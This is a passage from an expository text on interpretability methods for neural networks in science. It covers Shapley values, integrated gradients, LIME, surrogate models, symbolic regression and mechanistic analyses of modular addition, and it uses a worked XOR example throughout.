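Lundberg and Lee proved that, within a certain class of methods, only the Shapley value has three desirable properties, which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists as local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Roughly, the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But exact values can take a lot of computation, because the number of groups of features doubles with each added feature. The heavy-Higgs network with all 28 inputs would need about 268 million groups for one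 collision. In practice, programs approximate the values.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a cheaper method, integrated gradients. The obvious score for a feature is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that feature, but it can be zero for a feature that clearly matters. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. Integrated gradients therefore collects the slopes along a straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

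IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xⱼ at b + α(x − b)] dα.

As the input goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The integral is the average slope, 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough to approximate the integral.

Both methods are complete, meaning that each method's scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

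### What the scores average away

The two methods give the XOR network the same scores in each of these cases:

| Input | Output | Baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

When both switches are on, the switch added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second lowers it back to 0. Each switch comes first in one of the two orders, so each scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Integrated gradients also gives each switch zero, because the output rises to 1 halfway along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then falls back to 0. Anyone who took zero to mean "irrelevant" would wrongly conclude that neither switch matters, since flipping either one would change the output.

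With (0, 0) as the baseline, the second switch in the input (1, 0) scores 0 because its value matches the baseline, even though flipping it would turn the output from 1 to 0. With (1, 1) as the baseline, the scores swap. Each set of scores correctly explains a different comparison. The output differs from the output at (0, 0) because the first switch is on, and from the output at (1, 1) because the second is off.

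The scores don't show the interaction between the inputs. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the network computes x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. At (1, 1), each input contributes 1 by itself and their combination contributes −2. The Shapley value splits the −2 equally, so each input scores 1 − 1 = 0. A reader who sees only these scores misses the −2, which h2 supplies and which makes the network compute XOR.

Using more baselines does not help. If SHAP averages over all four rows of the XOR table, both inputs score 0.25 when the output is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0, so the scores only repeat the output.

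Shapley values also cannot distinguish the XOR network with h2 from the one that subtracts the inputs from each other, because both give the same four outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a virtue and require identical scores for any two networks that give identical outputs for all inputs, since the same training procedure can arrive at either. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know which inputs matter, but it means that such scores contain no information about how a network calculates its outputs.

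### Two uses in science

*What is the Machine Learning?* (Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek, 2017) investigates what information networks use by removing information from the data, a procedure called data planing. The study simulated a million proton collisions to study a hypothetical particle, the Z′, with a mass of 1 TeV (1,000 GeV). The Z′ decays into an electron and a positron, but ordinary electromagnetic processes produce the same pairs. The networks had to classify collisions by whether a Z′ had been present, using eight numbers per collision: the energy and three momentum components of both the electron and the positron.

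The best clue is the combined mass of the pair, which a physicist can calculate from the eight numbers. An attribution method could not have identified it, because it scores only the network's inputs, and the mass is not one of them.

Planing weights each event in inverse proportion to how common its mass is among events of the same type. Suppose 900 signal events and 100 background events have masses near 1 TeV. Each signal event gets a weight of 1/900 and each background event 1/100, so both types count equally at that mass. After the same correction at every other mass, the mass no longer helps tell signal from background. Chang and colleagues then trained new networks on the weighted events.

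In the simplest version of the test, the deep network's score, on the same scale as in the heavy-Higgs test, fell from 0.989 to 0.494, which is no better than guessing. In a second version, the Z′ interacted only with left-handed particles. A network without hidden layers still scored 0.627 after the mass was removed, so the data contained another clue, mostly a difference in rapidity (a measure of motion along the beam) between the electron and the positron. With both clues removed, the deep network scored 0.532. Chang and colleagues did not determine whether the small remainder above chance came from physics or from sorting events into bins.

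Planing changes the data instead of scoring inputs, and it tests new networks rather than the original. In the simplest version, it still supports fairly safe conclusions about the original. If only the mass distinguishes the two kinds of event, a network that separates them almost perfectly must be using the mass or something equivalent. The conclusions would be weaker if the events contained two separate clues that were each almost sufficient. A new network could then succeed with the second clue, which would not show that the original had ignored the first.

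In 2020 Andrew Senior and colleagues at DeepMind applied integrated gradients to the first version of AlphaFold, their system for predicting protein structures. They chose pairs of amino acids in one protein and calculated which parts of the input most affected the predicted distance between the two amino acids in each pair.

In both cases, the researchers had something to compare the results with. Chang and colleagues knew from theory that the mass was the only difference in the simplest version, and biologists can determine a protein's structure by experiment. Boge makes a similar point in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* about attempts to turn a network's findings into a model that people can read. Those attempts have used well-understood benchmark data, and doing the same with data that nobody understands yet might be much harder.

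### Checking the methods

A heatmap that highlights the dog in a photograph is not enough to show that the network relies on the dog, because a program that merely traced outlines would highlight it too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmap methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant, produced much the same heatmap with random weights. Passing rules out only this fault, since a heatmap can depend on the weights and still mislead people about them.

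Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six feature attribution methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). The methods often identified different features as most important, and data scientists often used rules of thumb to choose between them.

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose one unit of chemical A combines with one unit of chemical B to make one unit of a product, so that the yield is min(A, B). A chemist has one unit of A and three of B, and the baseline is none of either. Integrated gradients gives A all the credit for the yield, because A limits the yield all the way along the straight line from the baseline to these amounts. The Shapley value gives each chemical half the credit, because neither produces anything alone. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this function as an example, say that preferring one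 result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

They had hoped to settle such choices with axioms, and argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves that integrated gradients is unique under four other sets of axioms. But the axioms themselves still have to be chosen, and someone who thinks A and B deserve equal credit will want different ones.

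Shapley values also require choosing how to fill in the features left out, because mixing actual and baseline values can create impossible inputs. An electron at these energies has a momentum almost equal to its energy (in units where the speed of light is 1), so a particle with the energy of one electron and the momentum of another could not be an electron. We may learn little about real collisions from a network's response to it. A different version of SHAP avoids this by filling in only values that fit the known ones. But if a network uses x1 and ignores x2, and the two are always equal in the data, this version gives both the same score.

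*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) looks for a way to judge explanations without knowing the right one in advance, since for most networks nobody does. It proposes that several methods should give the same explanation in comparable contexts. Because they could all agree and be wrong, each method must first give consistent explanations in related cases. These demands are sensible, but explanations that meet them can still be misread. For the XOR network, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give zeros at (1, 1), and do so every time. A careless reader could still take the zeros to mean that the network does not rely on its inputs, which neither method tests.

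### Why the scores cannot predict small changes

People often want to know how a network's output would change if one feature were slightly different. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, and a doctor might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can be no better than guessing at answering such questions. They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, the method gives each feature the same score it would give for that feature's function alone.

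The theorem makes two assumptions. The baseline must give some weight to values outside the small range of interest around the input, as a blank image or a varied set of training examples normally does. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any behavior of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Large enough neural networks that use max(0, z) can do this.

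Now suppose someone sees only the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that the output falls or that it rises as a feature increases. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favorable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

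Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no way of reading the scores can guarantee a better combination.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but give the feature the same attribution score. For example, both models might rate loan applicants by their years in their current job, with zero years as the baseline. Both give 60 points for ten years and 20 points for none. Between nine and eleven years, the first model adds a point per year and the second subtracts one. Below nine years, each follows a straight line down to 20 points at zero. By completeness, the feature's attribution score is 60 − 20 = 40 in both models. An applicant with ten years who is told only this score cannot know whether staying another year would raise their rating. With more features, linearity allows the same construction for each feature separately.

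The XOR network shows the same problem, although the theorem does not cover features with only two values. Changing the weight on h2 from −2 to −1 makes the network compute "or", which outputs 1 when at least one switch is on. At (1, 0), with (0, 0) as the baseline, the first switch gets a score of 1 and the second a score of 0 in both networks. But turning on the second switch changes the XOR network's output to 0, while the "or" network's output stays at 1.

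The theorem concerns the least favorable model, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They trained ten networks on each and varied single features by up to 10 percent of their range. They checked whether the scores had predicted which way the output changed, and whether it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

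The objection therefore has little support from these tests. A better defence of SHAP is that its scores are meant to divide up the difference from a baseline, which they do correctly, and were never meant to predict the effects of small changes. But scientists do read them as such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who studied the rules for admitting patients to cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on a measure of survival. This does not follow, as the two zeros at (1, 1) show.

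*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, showing that separate scores for each feature fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It recommends scoring groups of features instead. This works perfectly for XOR, because scores of 1 for each switch and −2 for the pair describe the whole function. Choosing the groups is difficult, however, because 28 features can form 268 million of them.

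Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the effect of small changes directly, by making them and running the network again. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90 percent of cases in which a network is sensitive to a group of ten pixels, with no false alarms, provided that the network's output cannot change too steeply. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, but four runs are enough to test every such change in the XOR network.

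### Testing an explanation outside the network

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, accept that attribution scores are fallible and propose using them to form hypotheses. Scientists would combine the scores with what they know about the subject, derive a prediction that rival explanations do not share, and test it with a new experiment.

One of their examples is a network that Schuhmacher and colleagues trained to recognise images of tissue containing tumours. A heatmap highlighted regions that suggested the network had found the tumours, but the network might have been responding to bright pixels instead. The researchers therefore stained the tissue to locate the tumours, and the results matched the heatmap.

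Boge and Mosig use probabilities to describe what such a test achieves. Suppose a researcher considers the two explanations equally likely, and gives agreement a probability of 0.9 if the heatmap marks tumours and 0.2 if it marks bright pixels. If the test then shows agreement, the probability that the heatmap marks tumours rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 percent. It would have stayed at 50 percent if agreement had been equally likely under both explanations.

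The staining shows that the highlighted regions contain tumours. It is weaker evidence that the network relied on those regions, because a faulty heatmap might also highlight them. To test whether the network relied on them, researchers would have to alter the regions and see whether the network's output changed.

In another study, a heatmap indicated that a network used mucus-filled regions to recognise tumours with a particular defect in DNA repair. Pathologists already knew that such tumours often have these regions. Boge and Mosig point out that the interpretation of the heatmap relied almost entirely on this earlier knowledge, and that the heatmap led to no new prediction.

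Their most successful example comes from drug research and uses random forests, which are collections of decision trees, instead of deep networks. Feldmann and colleagues trained them to recognise compounds that act on two particular proteins instead of one. Shapley values identified the atoms that mattered most, and in several compounds these atoms formed the structure of caffeine. A few compounds in the data contained caffeine but acted on only one protein, and the models misclassified almost all of them. These errors are better evidence that the models relied on caffeine than the Shapley values alone, because they are the errors one would expect from models that did.

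Whether caffeine actually causes the double effect is another question. Feldmann and colleagues found an earlier study in which a different set of caffeine derivatives also acted on both proteins. Boge and Mosig conclude that a connection with caffeine is the only reasonable explanation left, which is a little too strong because those derivatives also had side chains that may have contributed to the effect. As Boge and Mosig suggest, chemists could find out more by comparing a varied group of compounds that contain caffeine with a varied group that do not.

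## Can a simpler model make the network understandable?

Attribution scores rate input features one at a time and leave out how the network combines them. A surrogate model can show how features combine, because it is a complete but simpler model that researchers fit to the network's outputs. It may be a weighted sum that holds only near one input, a decision tree or list of rules that covers every input, or a mathematical formula. Researchers judge a surrogate by its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the network. Fidelity can mean producing the same outputs or relying on the same features, and a surrogate can do one without the other.

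### A weighted sum near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations" and explains one output at a time. Suppose a classifier has assigned a message in an online discussion group to a topic. LIME makes many copies of the message, deletes random words from each and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a weighted sum of the words to the classifier's outputs. Copies that are more like the original count for more, and the sum can include only as many words as the user thinks a person can take in. In symbols, LIME looks for the weighted sum g that minimises

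Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²,

where f is the classifier, z a copy and z′ the list of words left in it. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and the user sets σ to decide how fast. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

One of Ribeiro and colleagues' classifiers separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94 percent of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. The word occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. Any English reader could see from this that the classifier should not be trusted on other texts.

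LIME has more trouble with the XOR network. If all four inputs count equally, LIME returns the useless constant 0.5, with a coefficient of zero on both switches. Giving nearby inputs more weight helps a little. Suppose LIME explains the output for (1, 1), which has a weight of 1, and each input with one switch off has a weight of 1/2 and the input with both off has a weight of 1/4. The best fit is then 2/9 + k/3, where k is the number of switches turned off. It gives 0.22, 0.56 and 0.89 for zero, one and two switches off, but the network gives 0, 1 and 0. If the weights are instead 1, 1/10 and 1/100, the fit gives 0.02, 0.83 and 1.65. A user would correctly learn that turning off either switch alone raises the output, but would wrongly conclude that turning off both raises it further.

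Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no faithful weighted sum. LIME can at least measure how well its sum fits the copies and report this to the user. Vocabulary also limits the explanation. For example, a list of patches cannot express that a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their brownish tint. The result also depends on which copies LIME makes, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this random sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

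### A tree for every input

Researchers can describe a whole network by running it on many inputs and growing a decision tree that reproduces its outputs. A tree with only four leaves, or end points, reproduces XOR exactly, with one leaf for each combination of the switches. Even so, a common way of growing trees could miss it. At each step, the program picks the single feature that best separates the ones from the zeros. Neither switch helps at the start, because half the outputs are 1 whether a given switch is on or off. A program that stopped there would also return the constant 0.5.

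Trees can also become too large to read. Suppose a network reads 20 switches and outputs 1 when an odd number are on. Every path through an exact tree has to check all 20 switches, so the tree needs 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million. The rule itself fits in one sentence, so a huge tree doesn't prove that a network computes something complicated.

Páez discusses a more practical case in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*. Bastani and colleagues extracted a single decision tree from a random forest that classified patients as being at high or low risk of type II diabetes, based on their diagnoses, medications and demographic data. The tree predicted less well than the forest, but better than other simple models trained on the same data. In a test of understanding, people who used the tree answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly than people who used a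 list of rules.

According to Páez, a patient could learn from this tree that lower cholesterol together with less smoking would change how the forest classifies them. Doctors would need other evidence to know whether the same changes prevent diabetes, and Páez accepts that such surrogates do not supply causal information by themselves.

Páez also requires that the input features mean something to the user, as cholesterol and smoking do. The 21 low-level features of the heavy-Higgs network would be a poor basis for a tree, because a mass depends on several energies and momenta at once, and a tree that checks one number at a time would need very many branches to approximate it. Physicists could build the surrogate from the seven masses instead, but it would leave out something the network had learned that the masses do not capture.

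### A formula for gravity

Symbolic regression searches for a formula. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which imitates evolution. A program starts with a population of candidate formulas, keeps the better ones, exchanges parts between them and makes random changes. It favors short formulas because a long enough formula can fit almost anything.

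In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used this method to recover Newton's law of gravitation from the motion of the solar system. They took NASA's data on 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained a network on the first 30 years and kept the last three for testing.

The network treated the bodies as points and joined each of the 465 pairs with a line. For each line, a small neural network calculated a vector from the distance and direction between the two bodies. The program added up the vectors acting on each body and divided the total by a number specific to that body to get its predicted acceleration. Training adjusted these numbers along with the network's weights, and the predicted accelerations came within about 0.2 percent of the real ones.

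The researchers then recorded 500 outputs of the small network and searched for a formula that would reproduce them. The program tried more than 100 million. The one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's:

**F** = −G · M₁ · M₂ · **r** / r³,

where **F** is the force, **r** the displacement between the bodies, r its length, G a constant, and M₁ and M₂ the numbers belonging to the two bodies, which are therefore their masses. The masses that the network had learned were off by 9.1 percent on average. When the researchers put the formula in place of the small network and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 percent. The formula also predicted the orbits in the three test years more accurately than the network had.

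Much of the physics was in the program before training began. Lemos and colleagues built in Newton's second law by having the program divide force by mass to get acceleration. They built in the third law by making the two force vectors for each pair of bodies equal and opposite. They also assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up, and that the law is the same everywhere and in every direction. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), a forerunner of the study, points out that the parts of such a network correspond to force and to the adding of forces. Lemos and colleagues also chose the coordinates, put distances on a logarithmic scale, and allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in the formula. They acknowledge that they could not have recovered the law without such assumptions. The program still had to find out how force depends on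 mass and distance, and doing so was a real result, though the problem was much smaller than the one Newton solved.

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports that researchers also applied the approach to a detailed simulation of dark matter and found a previously unknown formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby structures.

### The same answers from different features

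The small network in the solar-system study calculated a force, so its outputs were already a physical quantity. A classifier outputs something close to yes or no. Even if it relies on a simple quantity g, it may stretch and squash g until no formula for the output is recognisable. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, gets around this by comparing gradients. If the network computes f = φ(g), where φ is any reversible stretching, then

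∇f = φ′(g) · ∇g.

The stretching changes the gradient's length but not the line along which it points. For example, if g = x1² + 2·x2², its gradient at (1, 1) is (2, 4). If the network computes g³ instead, the gradient there is (54, 108), which points the same way. Wetzel therefore searches for a formula whose gradients line up with the network's at every data point.

Wetzel tested the method on six artificial tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. It recovered the exact form of four of the formulas behind the tasks and close approximations to the other two. Searching the data directly for a formula, without a network, succeeded in only three tasks. Wetzel had chosen the formulas, though, and allowed the search to use every operation they contained. A scientist whose network has found an unknown quantity would not know which operations to allow.

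A seventh test matters more for the debate about surrogates, because it illustrates Wetzel's point that "replication is not interpretation". Every example contained two products, x1·x2 and x3·x4, which were either both above 1 or both below 1, so either product was enough to classify it. A formula fitted directly to the data used only x1·x2, while the network, according to Wetzel's method, used the sum x1·x2 + x3·x4. The formula and the network would classify an example with products of 1.2 and 0.3 differently, because 1.2 is above 1 but the sum, 1.5, is below 2. The data contained no such example, so the formula and the network could give the same answer every time while using different quantities.

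### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that surrogates fail whether or not they always agree with the original model. If a surrogate always agrees, nobody needs the original. If it agrees 90 percent of the time, it is wrong about the original the other 10 percent, and users cannot trust its explanations.

For a scientist, replacing the network with a simpler model can be a success. Lemos and colleagues trained a network and then replaced it with Newton's formula, but they needed the network to find the formula, because searching the raw data for it would have taken vastly longer. Rudin also accepts complex models as tools for discovery, but objects to relying on them for decisions about people.

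Occasional disagreement is a more serious problem, although a user can run both models on the case at hand to see whether they agree. This check does not address the objection Rudin considers more important, that a surrogate may give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

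Suppose a network predicts new arrests from past arrests alone. In one group 90 percent of people have been arrested before, and in another group of the same size 10 percent have. A surrogate that uses only a person's group will match the network's predictions 90 percent of the time, even though the network does not use group membership. Researchers can expose the surrogate's mistake by changing a person's group but not their past arrests and running the network again, because its output will stay the same.

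Such cases have led critics to compare surrogates to rationalisations, the respectable reasons people invent for decisions they made on other grounds. Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that surrogates give people only "ersatz understanding". In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) restates the charge as the argument that surrogates compute a different function from the network and imitate its outputs imperfectly, and that a model with both faults probably does not provide much understanding.

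### Idealisation or error

Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both faults but argues that they can still provide understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. For example, the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours.

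According to Fleisher, idealisations like these simplify a model, show what makes no difference and focus attention on one pattern among many. LIME does all three. It uses a weighted sum, which is simple. When it greys out the animal in a picture and leaves the snow, it shows that the animal made no difference to the label. And by making small changes to a loan application, it focuses attention on the kind of change an applicant could realistically make.

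The comparison with the ideal gas law is weakest where a surrogate treats something as irrelevant. Physicists know when they can ignore the size and attraction of molecules, because the more accurate van der Waals equation includes both. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 degrees Celsius, the ideal gas law gives a pressure 0.4 percent higher than the van der Waals equation in 25 litres, and about 60 percent higher in a quarter of a litre. Nobody has a similar equation for the error in a typical LIME explanation. The simple sum in the XOR example gives both switches a weight of zero, even though they alone determine the output.

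A simpler model's departure from the network is a harmless idealisation if it makes little difference to the answer to the user's question, over the inputs the user cares about. Near (1, 1), the better of the two LIME fits is a reasonable idealisation for someone who will turn off only one switch, and an error for someone who might turn off both. Users also need evidence that the difference is small. Fleisher agrees that people should trust surrogates, like other scientific models, only with evidence, and concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree and that people can construct models that fool such methods. Checking is easier here than in biology, however, because anyone with access to a network can run it on another input, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of vampire bats.

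The formula for gravity also differed from its network, because the formula was more accurate. That is an improvement for an astronomer. But an engineer who wanted to know why the network's predicted orbits drifted from the real ones after several months would learn little from the formula, because it does not contain the network's mistakes.

Páez doubts that simple surrogates are idealisations in either of two familiar senses. Scientists make some idealisations for convenience and hope to remove them later, but restoring all of a surrogate's missing detail would give back the original model. Other idealisations keep only the true causes of a phenomenon, whereas many different surrogates can imitate a model equally well. Páez values surrogates for what people can do with them, such as predict how a change in the input would affect the output. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez accepts that surrogates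 are always false, and so are not explanations in the strict sense, but argues that they can be "true enough" to provide understanding.

On this account, a surrogate needs reasonable fidelity, and researchers have to test whether its intended users understand it. Such tests are less common than they should be. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the output. Only 36 included user studies.

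The existence of many equally good surrogates matters less than Páez suggests. One tree for XOR starts with the first switch and another with the second, but neither misrepresents what the network depends on. In the arrest example, a tree based on group membership does misrepresent it, and an experiment on the network can show this. Surrogates can therefore be judged against the network itself, even if many of them match its outputs.

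A simpler model that meets that standard may still provide only a modest kind of understanding. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a faithful description of a reliable model can help people grasp how things in a subject are connected, but not why.

### Models that people can read from the start

Rudin recommends avoiding the dilemma by starting with models that people can read, such as short lists of rules. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age or the year a cable was laid, Rudin says there is often no significant difference in accuracy between these models and more complex ones. Many researchers expect readable models to be less accurate, but Rudin calls it a myth that they have to be. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance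 differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of 130-entry forms will contain at least one mistake.

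Páez describes a similar result from Jung and colleagues, who studied 165,000 decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. Their checklist used only a defendant's age and earlier failures to appear in court and did as well as random forests with 64 features. Simple checklists were also competitive in 22 other areas of decision-making.

These comparisons date from 2018 or earlier and concern tables of features that people had already defined. Fleisher notes that many developers see a clear advantage for deep networks in tasks such as image recognition and translation. Rudin thinks designers can make even image classifiers more interpretable in some respects without losing accuracy, but grants that interpretability is much harder to define for them.

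The heavy-Higgs test suggests that a simpler model's performance depends heavily on the features it is given. Boosted decision trees came close to the deep network when both had only the masses that physicists had worked out, but fell far behind with the low-level features. Even boosted trees are too numerous to read, and a single tree short enough to read would probably have done worse.

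## Can a network be understood by taking it apart or by asking it?

Replacing a network with a readable model does not show how the network works. A physicist can investigate that by examining the network's internal parts, as researchers in mechanistic interpretability do. If the network produces language, the physicist can also ask it to explain itself.

### Addition on a circle

The best case for taking networks apart comes from a small network that adds numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Clocks add modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

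The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. An attention layer combined information about the two numbers and passed it to 512 hidden units. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got almost all the others right too.

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns each number n into a point on a circle, at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It stores the cosine and sine of that angle. To add a and b, it uses an identity from school trigonometry,

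cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb),

and a similar one for the sine. This gives the angle of the sum. Multiples of 113 drop out by themselves, because every full turn leads back to the same point. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

A single circle would be unreliable. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the number next to it 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network adds the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the number next to it about −2.

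The first clue to this mechanism came from a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into regular waves. The weights that encode the input numbers made significant use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers used five of those six.

The researchers then tested their explanation by altering the network. A formula with a single frequency fitted 433 of the 512 hidden units well, and replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent and did not affect accuracy. The output layer mostly uses ten combinations of the hidden units, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only these ten combinations halved the loss, while removing only these ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

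Knowing the mechanism also helped explain the training. The network showed grokking, a sudden late improvement on new cases. At each stage of training, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the outputs and measured how much worse the network did on the training pairs. This effect grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs hardly changed, so the circles were forming gradually during that time. The sudden improvement came later, when the pressure to keep weights small removed what the network had memorised.

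This is about as complete as explanations of trained networks get. It took a lot of manual work on a task whose mathematics was already well understood, and Nanda and colleagues say that larger models would require automated methods.

### One mechanism or two?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks seemed to add differently. They called the mechanism that uses the trigonometric identity the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the points for the two numbers and uses its direction from the centre. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their midpoint is at 15 degrees, and doubling this gives 30 degrees, or one o'clock.

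The method fails if the two numbers lie opposite each other, as 1 and 7 do, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Several circles help because numbers opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another. In a network whose attention layer could not learn, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the outputs, and the Clock formula only about 75 percent. This network answered 33 percent of the pairs correctly with one circle left and 91 percent with three.

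McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed that there are two mechanisms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), they describe both as versions of one general method. Each hidden unit responds to a group of possible answers that are close together on its circle, and units with different circles together narrow the possibilities to one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a positive whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

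Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They analysed units with the same frequency as a group rather than one by one. Even in the supposed Clock network, more than 99 percent of the variation in these units' inputs lay in a flat disc, as one would expect if the network were adding the two points as a Pizza network does. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

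After three years of work on one of the simplest tasks in the field, researchers still dispute the middle step of the best-known explanation. They do not dispute the circles and their frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues' experiments support most directly. Whether there is one mechanism or two also depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues count a Clock and a Pizza as the same algorithm, much as programmers do with two programs that differ only in how they store their data. But Zhong and colleagues measured differences between their networks' outputs that a common first step does not explain.

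A network can seem harder to interpret than it is when researchers analyze it with the wrong mathematics. This happened with networks that learned multiplication modulo a prime number. The Fourier transform that had worked for addition showed all frequencies at once, so researchers suspected a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) used a different transform and found a simple algorithm that turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, because 9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6 when divided by 7. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 5, the same as 2 × 6 = 12.

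### Finding features in larger networks

Large networks rarely have units that each follow one neat formula, because their features are distributed over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activity of a layer in terms of features that are mostly zero. If x is the list of the layer's activations, the autoencoder calculates

f = max(0, W·x + b) and x̂ = D·f + d,

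and training adjusts W, b, D and d to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term rewards an accurate copy x̂ of the activations, and the second penalises active features. There are usually far more features than units, and the user chooses λ to balance accuracy against sparsity.

The XOR variant whose last hidden units, u = h1 + h2 and v = h1 + 2·h2, hide the role of h2 is a simple test case. Its values (u, v) are (0, 0) when both switches are off, (1, 1) when one is on and (3, 4) when both are on. An autoencoder could describe this layer perfectly with two features:

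f₁ = max(0, 4u − 3v)

f₂ = max(0, v − u)

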